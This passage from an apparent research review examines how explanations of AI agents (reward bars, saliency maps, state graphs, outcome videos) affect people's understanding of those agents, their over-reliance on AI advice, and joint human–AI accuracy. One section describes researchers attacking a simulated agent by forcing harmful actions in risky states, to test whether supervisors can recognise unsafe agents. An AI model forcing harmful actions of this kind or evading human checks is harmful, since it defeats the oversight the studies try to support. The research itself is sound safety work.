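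The choice of moments people see may matter when an agent's preferences are close. One highway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. With reward bars, people identified this preference correctly 55% of the time if they saw HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44% if they saw a random sample. Without bars, the figures were 26% and 18%. The 95% confidence intervals for the two results with bars overlap (41–69% and 34–54%), so this is thin evidence that HIGHLIGHTS and reward bars complement each other.

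The results for a Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills are harder to interpret. About 30% of people answered correctly with HIGHLIGHTS, whether or not they had reward bars. With a random sample of moments, 20% answered correctly with bars and 12% without. Seeing the moments HIGHLIGHTS selected seems to have mattered more here than seeing the bars.

### Expected rewards and visible outcomes

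Amitai and colleagues found a clearer benefit from combining explanations. They paired reward bars with their COViz videos, which show the outcomes of a highway-driving agent's first and second choices. They analysed answers from 115 people, who each saw one type of explanation for three agents and judged which rewards carried more weight for each agent.

People were right 31% of the time with a summary that had neither outcome videos nor reward bars, 42% with the videos, 45% with the bars and 64% with both. The combination was significantly better than each of the others, and the videos and the bars did not differ significantly. The combination helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences were for changing lanes and for being in the right-hand lane, which are easy to confuse because a car has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane.

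How good these scores are depends on how often guessing would have been right. If participants chose between two rewards, guessing would be right half the time, and only the combination would beat it. If they could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in Septon and colleagues' study, guessing would be right a third of the time. Amitai and colleagues describe both the videos and the bars as better than guessing, which is consistent with participants having three possible answers.

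The combined explanation also included reward bars for the agent's second choice, which neither explanation had alone. The reward-bar group saw bars only for the action the agent chose. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars rather than from watching the videos.

A second study gave all three explanations to each of its 49 participants. Accuracy was almost the same as in the first study, at 40% with videos, 48% with bars and 63% with the combination. The combination always came last, so practice could have raised its score, but the first study did not have this problem. When participants ranked the explanations, 28 put the videos first, although these had produced the lowest accuracy. Twenty-six put the combination last, and one participant called it "too confusing".

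The combination also seems more robust when the states are poorly chosen. Amitai and colleagues repeated their main study with randomly sampled states. All the explanations helped about equally when a state was informative, but only the combination did better than chance when it was not.

### Recognising an unsafe agent

A supervisor may care more about whether an agent will crash than about what it prefers. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) tested local, global and combined explanations with 270 people and a simulated agent that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The local explanation gave two estimates for a single moment: the reward the agent could still earn and the risk that it would break a safety rule. The global explanation was a graph in which each box stood for a group of similar states and each arrow for an action. The combined explanation, xSRL, added the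 two estimates to the boxes.

The researchers attacked the agent by forcing it to take harmful actions in risky states. Some versions of the agent had a safety mechanism to counter this. Participants said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach the target safely. When the agent had no safety mechanism, they were right 48.1% of the time with the local explanation and 60.4% with either the graph or the combination. When it had one, they were right 68.9% of the time with the local explanation, 73.7% with the graph and 77.4% with the combination.

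Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the graph. The risk estimates added nothing to the graph for unprotected agents, which a supervisor most needs to recognise. For protected agents they added less than four points, which could easily be chance with 90 people per type of explanation. One figure also appears to be wrong. Accuracy for one of the three safety mechanisms is listed as 40.2% with the graph alone, but it would have to be about 68% to produce the overall 73.7%.

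Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one with a safety mechanism and one without. Averaged over the three mechanisms, 70% chose correctly with the local explanation, 84% with the graph and 81% with the combination. But everyone had already watched a video of the unprotected agent failing and the protected one succeeding, so they could have chosen correctly without understanding the explanations.

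The graph did not describe the agent very accurately either. It predicted the agent's action correctly 63% of the time under normal conditions, and 32% to 43% of the time when the agent was under attack or had a safety mechanism. A supervisor who used the graph to anticipate the agent's next move would often be wrong, even if it gave a good idea of whether the agent would arrive.

### When the content fits the question

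The table summarises the comparisons, including the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues.

| Study | Explanations | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither | Describe how the agent decides | Only both were significantly better than neither |
| Anderson and colleagues | The same | Predict the next action | No explanation was best overall |
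| Huber and colleagues | Chosen or random clips, with or without saliency maps | Identify important objects and the better agent | Chosen clips helped, but maps had no significant effect |
| Septon and colleagues | Chosen or random moments, with or without reward bars | Identify the agent's priorities | Bars helped in both environments, chosen moments only in Pacman |
| Amitai and colleagues | Outcome videos, reward bars, both or neither | Identify the agent's priorities | 42%, 45%, 64% and 31% correct |
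| Shefin and colleagues | Local estimates, graph or both | Answer questions about unprotected agents | 48.1%, 60.4% and 60.4% correct |
| Towers and colleagues | Video of similar past behaviour, expected future rewards, next action or saliency map | Identify the agent's goal | 53.0%, 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% correct |

Explanations tend to help when they contain the kind of information people need for the task, and no type is best for every task. Reward bars did well when people had to identify an agent's priorities. Clips of important moments helped people choose the better player, and a graph of the whole route helped them judge whether an agent would arrive safely. Saliency maps mostly did poorly, but few of these tasks required people to identify which inputs an agent used. Saliency maps helped when Greydanus and colleagues gave students such a task, which was to spot an agent that relied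 on a row of dots.

This pattern is an interpretation of studies that differ in many other ways, and Towers and colleagues' results show that matching the explanation to the question isn't enough. Their chart of expected rewards clearly helped participants identify only one goal, losing a life (50.5% correct), even though such a chart should suit a question about goals, since an agent's goal is to maximize its rewards.

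From the video, people recognised the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they recognised the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They often mistook the dot-eater for the other, probably because the two behave alike much of the time. Only 11 of the 100 participants identified all four goals correctly from the video. A fleet manager could have the same difficulty telling apart two cars that drive alike in ordinary traffic for different reasons.

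An explanation can also look effective because people favour one answer when they guess. When the explanation was a sentence about the agent's next action, people correctly identified the goal of surviving 46.5% of the time, far more often than the other goals. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, although it was the right answer for only 100 of the 400. Towers and colleagues suspect that people naturally assume an agent wants to stay alive.

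### Do reward bars give away the answer?

Reward bars have an advantage when the question is which reward an agent prioritises, since a participant may only need to find the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well. If so, the bars' success shows that people can read a chart, but not that they understand the agent well enough to answer other questions.

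Some of the evidence supports this objection. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the bars gave students no clear overall advantage in predicting the agent's actions, which the bars don't directly reveal. Students who saw the bars may also have had a hint when they described the agent. The researchers had introduced the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, and one of the four ideas in the scheme for grading the descriptions was that the agent maximizes its score. Of the 46 students who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars.

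With bars alone, participants in Amitai and colleagues' two studies were right less than half the time, much less often than they should have been if the bars simply revealed the answer. One difficulty is that the bars describe particular moments, while the question is about the agent's priorities in general. A highway agent that prioritizes speed may still have a short speed bar when the road ahead is blocked.

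The decisions about tanks in Anderson and colleagues' experiment are the best evidence that people learned something more general. Students predicted each action before they saw the bars for that decision, so they could not read the answer from them. Those who had seen bars for earlier decisions still predicted best, apparently because they had learned that tanks brought the agent no points. The pattern covers only three of the 14 decisions, and the researchers noticed it afterwards, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

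The objection matters more to a driver who has to anticipate what the car will do in a new situation than to a fleet manager who only wants to know whether it puts speed before safety. For the manager's purpose, a chart that makes the answer obvious is a good explanation.

### Confidence and satisfaction

People's opinions of the explanations often bore little relation to how well they used them. In Amitai and colleagues' first study, people who saw only a summary were the least accurate (31% correct) but had the highest average satisfaction (5.4 out of 7). Those who saw both videos and bars were right about twice as often and gave an average of 5.29. None of the differences in satisfaction or confidence was significant, so a researcher who had collected only these ratings would not have known that one explanation worked much better than the others.

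Septon and colleagues likewise found that reward bars made people more accurate than videos did, but not more satisfied or confident. In Shefin and colleagues' study, only 40% of participants picked the safer agent when shown the local explanation of one safety mechanism, but 52.6% of the confidence ratings were high. When shown the graph for another mechanism, 90% picked the safer agent, but only 44.8% of the ratings were high.

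Participants may have ranked the combination of videos and bars low because people judge an explanation by how easy it is to use. The combination gave them more to consider, and Amitai and colleagues think mental overload explains the ranking. Participants also could not tell how much the extra effort had improved their answers.

People's ratings sometimes match their performance. In the task about important objects and strategies, Huber and colleagues found that people who saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV were more accurate and significantly more satisfied than people who saw random clips. In Towers and colleagues' study, the link between confidence and accuracy depended on the explanation. With the video of past behaviour, people were right 31.2% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60.3% of the time when they felt very confident. With the sentence about the next action, very confident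 answers were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a new explanation will make people confident only when they are right.

### Measuring what people can do

For this reason, Gyevnar and Towers argue that studies should measure an explanation's actionability, meaning its ability to affect what people do. They propose several objective measures besides predicting actions and identifying goals.

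One method is to ask people to predict the agent's next sub-goal. In Gyevnar and Towers' example, a soldier has to protect a villager from skeletons, and its next sub-goal is to cross the nearest bridge. This method suits agents that need hundreds of steps to reach their goal, and it allows explanations to mention the next action or the final goal. But sub-goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label each situation by hand.

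Researchers could also ask people to predict what would have to change for the agent to act differently. They can easily check an answer by running the agent in the changed state, although confirming that a change is the smallest possible takes a lot of computation. If one of the explanations is a counterfactual state, the test would be unfair to the other methods, because that state would usually contain the answer.

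When a person and an agent work together, researchers can measure the team's score. A team may do well without explanations, so the score is informative only when compared with the score of a team that receives none. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest counting conflicts, such as when the person and the agent block each other or try to do the same job. Conflicts are close to a real problem in teamwork but difficult to measure.

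Response time is easy to record in any of these tests, but it is a noisy measure and may reveal little about understanding. For three of the four explanations Towers and colleagues tested, the time people spent on correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly. With the fourth, a sentence about the next action, correct answers took longer, perhaps because people needed the extra time to imagine how that action would serve each goal.

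Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings, which can show what people prefer. An accurate explanation is of little use if people find it so tiring that they stop reading it. Most participants in Amitai and colleagues' second study might well have turned off the combination of explanations that helped them most.

### Games, small groups and low stakes

All these experiments used games or simple simulators, and some of the explanations would be hard to use with a more complex agent. The agent in Anderson and colleagues' game had only four possible actions, but its explanation required 24 reward bars, each with five saliency maps. The researchers cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions for StarCraft II, so a display for that game would have to leave out almost all of them.

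The participants were not professional supervisors either. Anderson and colleagues tested students, 78% of whom had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games. Most of the other studies recruited people online and paid them a few dollars, sometimes with small bonuses for correct answers. They had minutes to learn what a saliency map or a reward bar meant, and someone who used one every day might become much better at reading it. Towers and colleagues report that they didn't check whether participants were still attentive later in the survey, and that some found the explanations or the task itself confusing.

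Most groups had about 30 people, so a study was more likely than not to miss a difference of less than half a standard deviation. The null results for saliency maps therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, and the small differences between combined and single explanations in some studies may be due to chance.

Above all, participants had almost nothing to lose. Huber and colleagues came closest to testing a real decision by asking people which agent should play on their behalf and paying them 10 cents for a correct choice. No participant had to decide within two seconds whether to take the wheel or suffered a loss after accepting an agent's bad advice.

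## What explanations do to trust and joint decisions

Someone who understands an agent well can still make bad decisions with its help. A driver may know that the highway agent prioritizes the right-hand lane over speed and still follow its advice to move right when a stalled car is in that lane. To study such decisions, researchers give people advice from an AI system, with or without an explanation, and let them choose the final answer. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can count how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice.

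### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations that they reject. They also measure joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, and compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the AI alone. If the pair beats both, they call this complementary performance or human–AI synergy.

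When there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right one, so

joint accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance.

Suppose the highway agent only advises a driver, who can either change lanes or stay. Out of 100 recommendations, 80 are right. These invented figures show how an explanation could raise trust without improving decisions:

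| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 68 | 74 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Under-reliance | 15% | 7.5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With explanations, the driver accepts six more good recommendations and six more bad ones. Trust and agreement rise, but accuracy stays at 80%, which the driver could also reach by following every recommendation. The result may be worse than without explanations, since driving towards a stalled car is more dangerous than missing a chance to change lanes.

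Now suppose that 95 of the 100 recommendations are right and over-reliance and under-reliance are the same as before. Joint accuracy would rise from about 84% without explanations to 89% with them. A researcher could report that explanations improved the driver's decisions, although the driver catches fewer of the agent's errors with explanations and would reach 95% accuracy by never overriding it.

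People may also agree with advice because they would have chosen the same answer anyway. Some experiments therefore record a person's own answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the advice contradicts it. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) uses two such measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice.

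### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In nearly all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

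Bansal and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the questions. Participants who judged reviews earned extra money if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by always following the AI.

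Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was usually a feature attribution highlighting influential words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions. Each group had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without the AI, 89% when they saw its recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. On all three tasks, every group that had the AI's help was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation was significantly better than showing just the recommendation and confidence.

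On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages, as they did with the driver. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI made its mistakes on book reviews that most people found easy, so participants may have learned to distrust it.

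The study also tested two remedies. The first had a person choose the most convincing passages, in case the computed highlights were too poor to help, but accuracy did not improve significantly. The second highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but again their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer to benefit. Even so, 70% of those who saw both remedies together on the beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

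*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed these judgments of reviews alongside a separate study of deceptive texts, in which all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. It concludes that explanations can improve on people's unaided decisions more in some tasks than in others. Most people, for example, can already tell whether a beer review is positive. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

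### Attributions, examples and counterfactuals

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation on two tasks. In one task, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest consisted mainly of spruce and fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the subject of the crime task than that of the forest task. Each participant made 32 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the AI's prediction.

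Two of the explanations were feature attributions. "Feature importance" scored how much each feature affected the AI's predictions in general, while "feature contribution" scored how much it counted for or against a particular prediction. The others were similar past cases and counterfactuals. Wang and Yin looked for three benefits: a better understanding of the AI, awareness of when it was uncertain, and calibrated trust, which means trusting the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

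*Are Explanations Helpful?* found that many of the explanations brought none of these benefits on the forest task. On the crime task, feature contribution brought more of them than the other explanations did, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust. The counterfactual result is some evidence against the argument that counterfactuals suit people because they resemble how people explain their own decisions.

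Showing people similar past cases worked better than showing them feature attributions in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). In that experiment, feature attributions led people to accept wrong predictions and did not improve their decisions compared with having no AI. With similar cases, people over-relied on the AI less, and the person and AI together did better than either alone. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

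### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. Accepting advice takes almost no work, so people check it only if doing so seems worthwhile. In many experiments, an explanation doesn't make checking any easier. For example, to check an argument about a passage of text, someone has to read the passage, and could then answer the question without help.

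To test this, researchers asked people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. If the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants could therefore check the advice by following the path, which in a large maze is much easier than finding the way out.

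In the first of five studies, 340 people solved mazes of different sizes. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted wrong advice less often, and they were also more accurate in an exploratory analysis.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the explanation harder or easier to check. When they replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", people over-relied more than they did with the line and about as much as with no explanation, although the directions described the same path. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted wrong advice, but there were only 15 of them. In a study of 114 people, participants also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned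 them 1 cent.

These results support the view that an explanation improves joint decisions if it makes the answer easier for a person to check than to work out. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) refers to this idea in its title and states in its subtitle that explanations rarely enable complementary performance.

This account also fits the other experiments. Highlighted words show why the AI called a beer review positive, but a participant has to read the rest to find out whether it turns negative at the end. Most people have some idea of what makes another crime more likely, so they may notice if an attribution looks wrong. They are less likely to notice when the prediction is about spruce, because few know which soils suit it. A counterfactual shows where the AI's prediction would change, but not whether it should change there. Similar cases at least give people something to compare with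 the current case.

However, researchers can easily decide after an experiment that an explanation must have been hard to check. Of these researchers, only Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately varied the effort that checking took. They also designed the mazes so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Explanations of real agents often lack one. For example, when a highway agent has missed a stalled car, its reward bars show no sign of the error. A saliency map might reveal the omission, but only if the driver has time to look.

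### Loan decisions and counterfactuals

A more recent experiment gives counterfactuals some support. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus feature attributions, similar cases, rules or counterfactuals.

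Cau and Spano expected feature attributions to produce the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01, which neither attributions (p = 0.035) nor counterfactuals (p = 0.015) achieved. An unplanned analysis found that counterfactuals improved accuracy (p = 0.0015).

They emphasize that counterfactuals made people agree more with correct predictions, but their figures can also be interpreted differently. If their statistical model treats wrong predictions as the baseline, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong, but by only 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 when it was right. Almost all of the benefit would then have come from people rejecting bad advice, which is what a supervisor needs. The analysis was unplanned and covered eight loans, so another experiment would have to confirm this before it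 could outweigh Wang and Yin's result. Participants also found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than attributions.

The AI's confidence had a clearer effect than any explanation. The odds that people agreed with a prediction were about 3.4 times as high when the AI was confident. But the researchers had chosen the eight applications so that two of the four confident predictions were right, compared with three of the four unconfident ones.

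### Changing one's mind

An explanation can change a decision only if people pay attention to it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether 15 Portuguese students would finish their degrees or drop out. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Accepting every recommendation would have been slightly more accurate, since the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

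When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad, but only to some extent.

The explanations presented feature attributions as highlights in the table of student data, a bar chart, or a paragraph of text. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text and 4.9 times as high with the chart, while highlights made no significant difference. These estimates are very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for text runs from 2.0 to 21.7), but all three forms had the same content, so the presentation alone seems to have influenced people.

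Text was especially risky for people with no experience of AI. They switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

Most participants did not read the explanations closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the people who received it did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the recommendation and explanation together. The hidden instruction came in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so the 87% figure may exaggerate how little people usually read. But people took about half as long over their final answer whenever the AI agreed with them. This is a problem for supervision,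 because when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the person has the least reason to read the explanation that might expose it.

### Higher stakes

Johnson tested whether people check more carefully when more depends on the answer, as they did in the mazes when the payment rose. In the study, 52 participants looked for signs of an invented bone disease in images of invented creatures. The AI gave advice without explanations and was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was mild and that up to £1.50 of their pay depended on their accuracy. The other group read that it was life-threatening, and they stood to lose up to £4.50.

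The high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted wrong advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, but this link disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson interprets this as a growing tendency to defer to the AI, but the odds ratios (3.09 and 0.32) multiply to about 1, which suggests only that extra time no longer helped.

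The verification account may explain why higher rewards reduced over-reliance in the mazes but not here. Participants who try harder can find the answer to a maze by tracing the path, but looking longer at an ambiguous image may only make them less sure. Johnson likewise suggests that people under pressure deferred to the AI because they could not confirm their own judgment. The experiment was small, though, and both groups gave the task the same high rating for importance (a median of 5 out of 5), so the stakes may not have felt very different. Trust ratings did not differ significantly either, so measuring trust alone would have missed the difference in reliance.

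### What 106 experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the accuracy or performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the experiments' 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive g means the pair did better.

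| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair with person alone | 0.64 |
| Pair with the better of person and AI | −0.23 |
| The same, when choosing between set answers | −0.27 |
| The same, when creating something open-ended | 0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, when the person was better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers study explanations and confidence displays less, and pay more attention to whether the person or the AI is better at the task and how to divide the work between them.

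This finding averages over very different explanations and tasks, so it doesn't show that all explanations are useless. The average could be close to zero if explanations help when they are easy to check and do harm when they merely persuade. Results vary a great deal. In the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

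One experiment in the meta-analysis illustrates why it matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

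### Explanations with feedback

Another possibility is that participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Participants were told the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the papers. The typical study was one session of 30 cases without practice or feedback.

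| Experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | Pair compared with the better of person and AI (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

With explanations but no feedback, pairs of a person and an AI clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from the outcomes whether the AI is reliable. For example, a driver who finds out which advice was wrong could notice that the agent's explanations often mention a clear lane just before a near miss, and learn to look twice.

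This is a correlation between studies that differed in other ways. None of them measured the effect of feedback by giving it to only some participants. Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows why such a comparison matters. Participants got feedback after every case, and human-AI pairs with explanations did better than either partner alone. But pairs that saw the AI's confidence and no explanation did just as well, so the explanations can't have been the reason.

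### Single predictions from weaker systems

Most of this evidence concerns single predictions, not agents acting over time, and the AI systems were far weaker than today's. The newest experiment in the meta-analysis appeared in mid-2023. Later researchers often weakened the AI on purpose, because people can't over-rely on an AI that makes no mistakes. Spillner and colleagues found that simple models predicted dropouts with over 95% accuracy, so they limited their model's training to get about the accuracy they wanted. Johnson reduced a model's accuracy from 90% to 69% by giving it unfamiliar images.

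Advice about a loan also differs from advice about driving because each loan application has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the last one. Accepting a bad lane change affects every later choice, and it may never be clear which decision caused the trouble. But a driver can undo some errors, for example by returning to the middle lane, so a supervisor might reasonably accept doubtful advice and watch what happens, which isn't possible with a single diagnosis.

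Checking is also likely to take more effort with an agent. A maze path is one line, but an agent's plan may contain hundreds of actions, and the written reasoning of a language-model agent can be very long. If people spend less than five seconds on a bar chart about one student, they are unlikely to study an explanation for each of those actions. Professional supervisors may also behave differently from the participants, nearly all of whom were amateurs. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies tested novices.

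### What a person can add to a much more accurate AI

AI now does much better than people on some tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. In very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials.

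Suppose such a physician has the final say in 100 of these cases. The AI is wrong in 17, so the physician can correct at most 17 errors. If the physician also rejects 17 of the AI's 83 correct diagnoses, about one in five, the pair can't do better than the AI alone. That would happen easily, because the physician's own diagnosis is right in only 36 cases and so must conflict with at least 47 of the AI's correct ones. If physicians kept their own answers in 52% of those conflicts, as Spillner and colleagues' participants did when the AI was right, they would reject about 24 correct diagnoses.

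Bansal and colleagues point out that a less accurate partner can still help if it makes different mistakes. But this works only if someone can tell which partner is wrong. The most promising cases are when a person knows something the AI doesn't. A physician may have heard about a symptom that is missing from the patient's record, and a driver may see a stalled car that the agent missed. An explanation could help by showing what information the AI used, so that the person can notice what is missing without needing to match the AI's skill.

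It may also be better to divide the work than to have a person review every decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, those pairs did slightly better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may have to decide for legal, ethical or safety reasons, or because the AI's aims don't match human values. In those cases, accuracy doesn't measure what the person contributes. If a passenger wants a slower, more cautious journey than the highway agent's rewards favour, better traffic predictions won't resolve the difference. The passenger needs to know what the agent is giving up for speed, and to have a way to change that trade-off.

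## Explanations designed for shared decisions

In most of the experiments on reliance, people saw reasons for an answer the AI had already given. Someone with a different answer learned why the AI's might be right, but not what was wrong with their own. Other designs start from the person's reasoning. Some researchers have asked people to decide before they see the advice. Others have predicted what people would choose so that the explanation can address that choice, or given evidence about every option without recommending one.

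### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment so that people think a decision through. Doctors do this with checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether it also reduces over-reliance on AI. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

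Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, along with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. In three other designs, people had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds before they saw the same information. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
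|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Over all the questions, cognitive forcing made no significant difference to performance, probably because it also led people to reject a little more of the good advice.

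The AI's errors were also fairly easy to notice for anyone who looked carefully, because it always overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which was visible in the picture. A pause would help less if the evidence of an error was hidden.

Average ratings only partly support cognitive forcing's reputation for being unpopular. People found these designs significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. The stronger evidence is that individual participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-generated plans for writing tasks, warns that too much disruption can reduce performance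 as well as trust.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with everyone else. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort chose both the best ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, which is not a significant difference. Cognitive forcing improved both groups' choice of which ingredient to replace by similar amounts.

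### Predicting what the person would choose

If people dislike having to answer first, a program could try to predict their answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people and examined whether they became better at the task. This matters for supervision, because someone who has learned nothing from the AI would find it hard to notice its mistakes.

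Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The system has four modules:

1. The task model chooses the AI's answer (the fact), which for Natalie is pilates.
2. The human model predicts what people are likely to choose (the foil), which is resistance training.
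3. The contrast module works out how the two answers differ.
4. The presentation module, a language model (GPT-4), turns the differences into text and adds background knowledge, such as how pilates improves flexibility.

Both models score an exercise y for a person x with a weighted sum:

f(x, y) = Σ_c w_c g_c(x, y)

Here g_c measures how well the exercise suits the person in one respect, such as intensity or flexibility, and w_c is the importance of that respect. The task model's weights come from an exercise scientist's choices, and the human model's from the choices of ordinary people working without help. The contrast module then uses the expert's weights to compare the two answers:

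Δ_c = w_c g_c(x, fact) − w_c g_c(x, foil)

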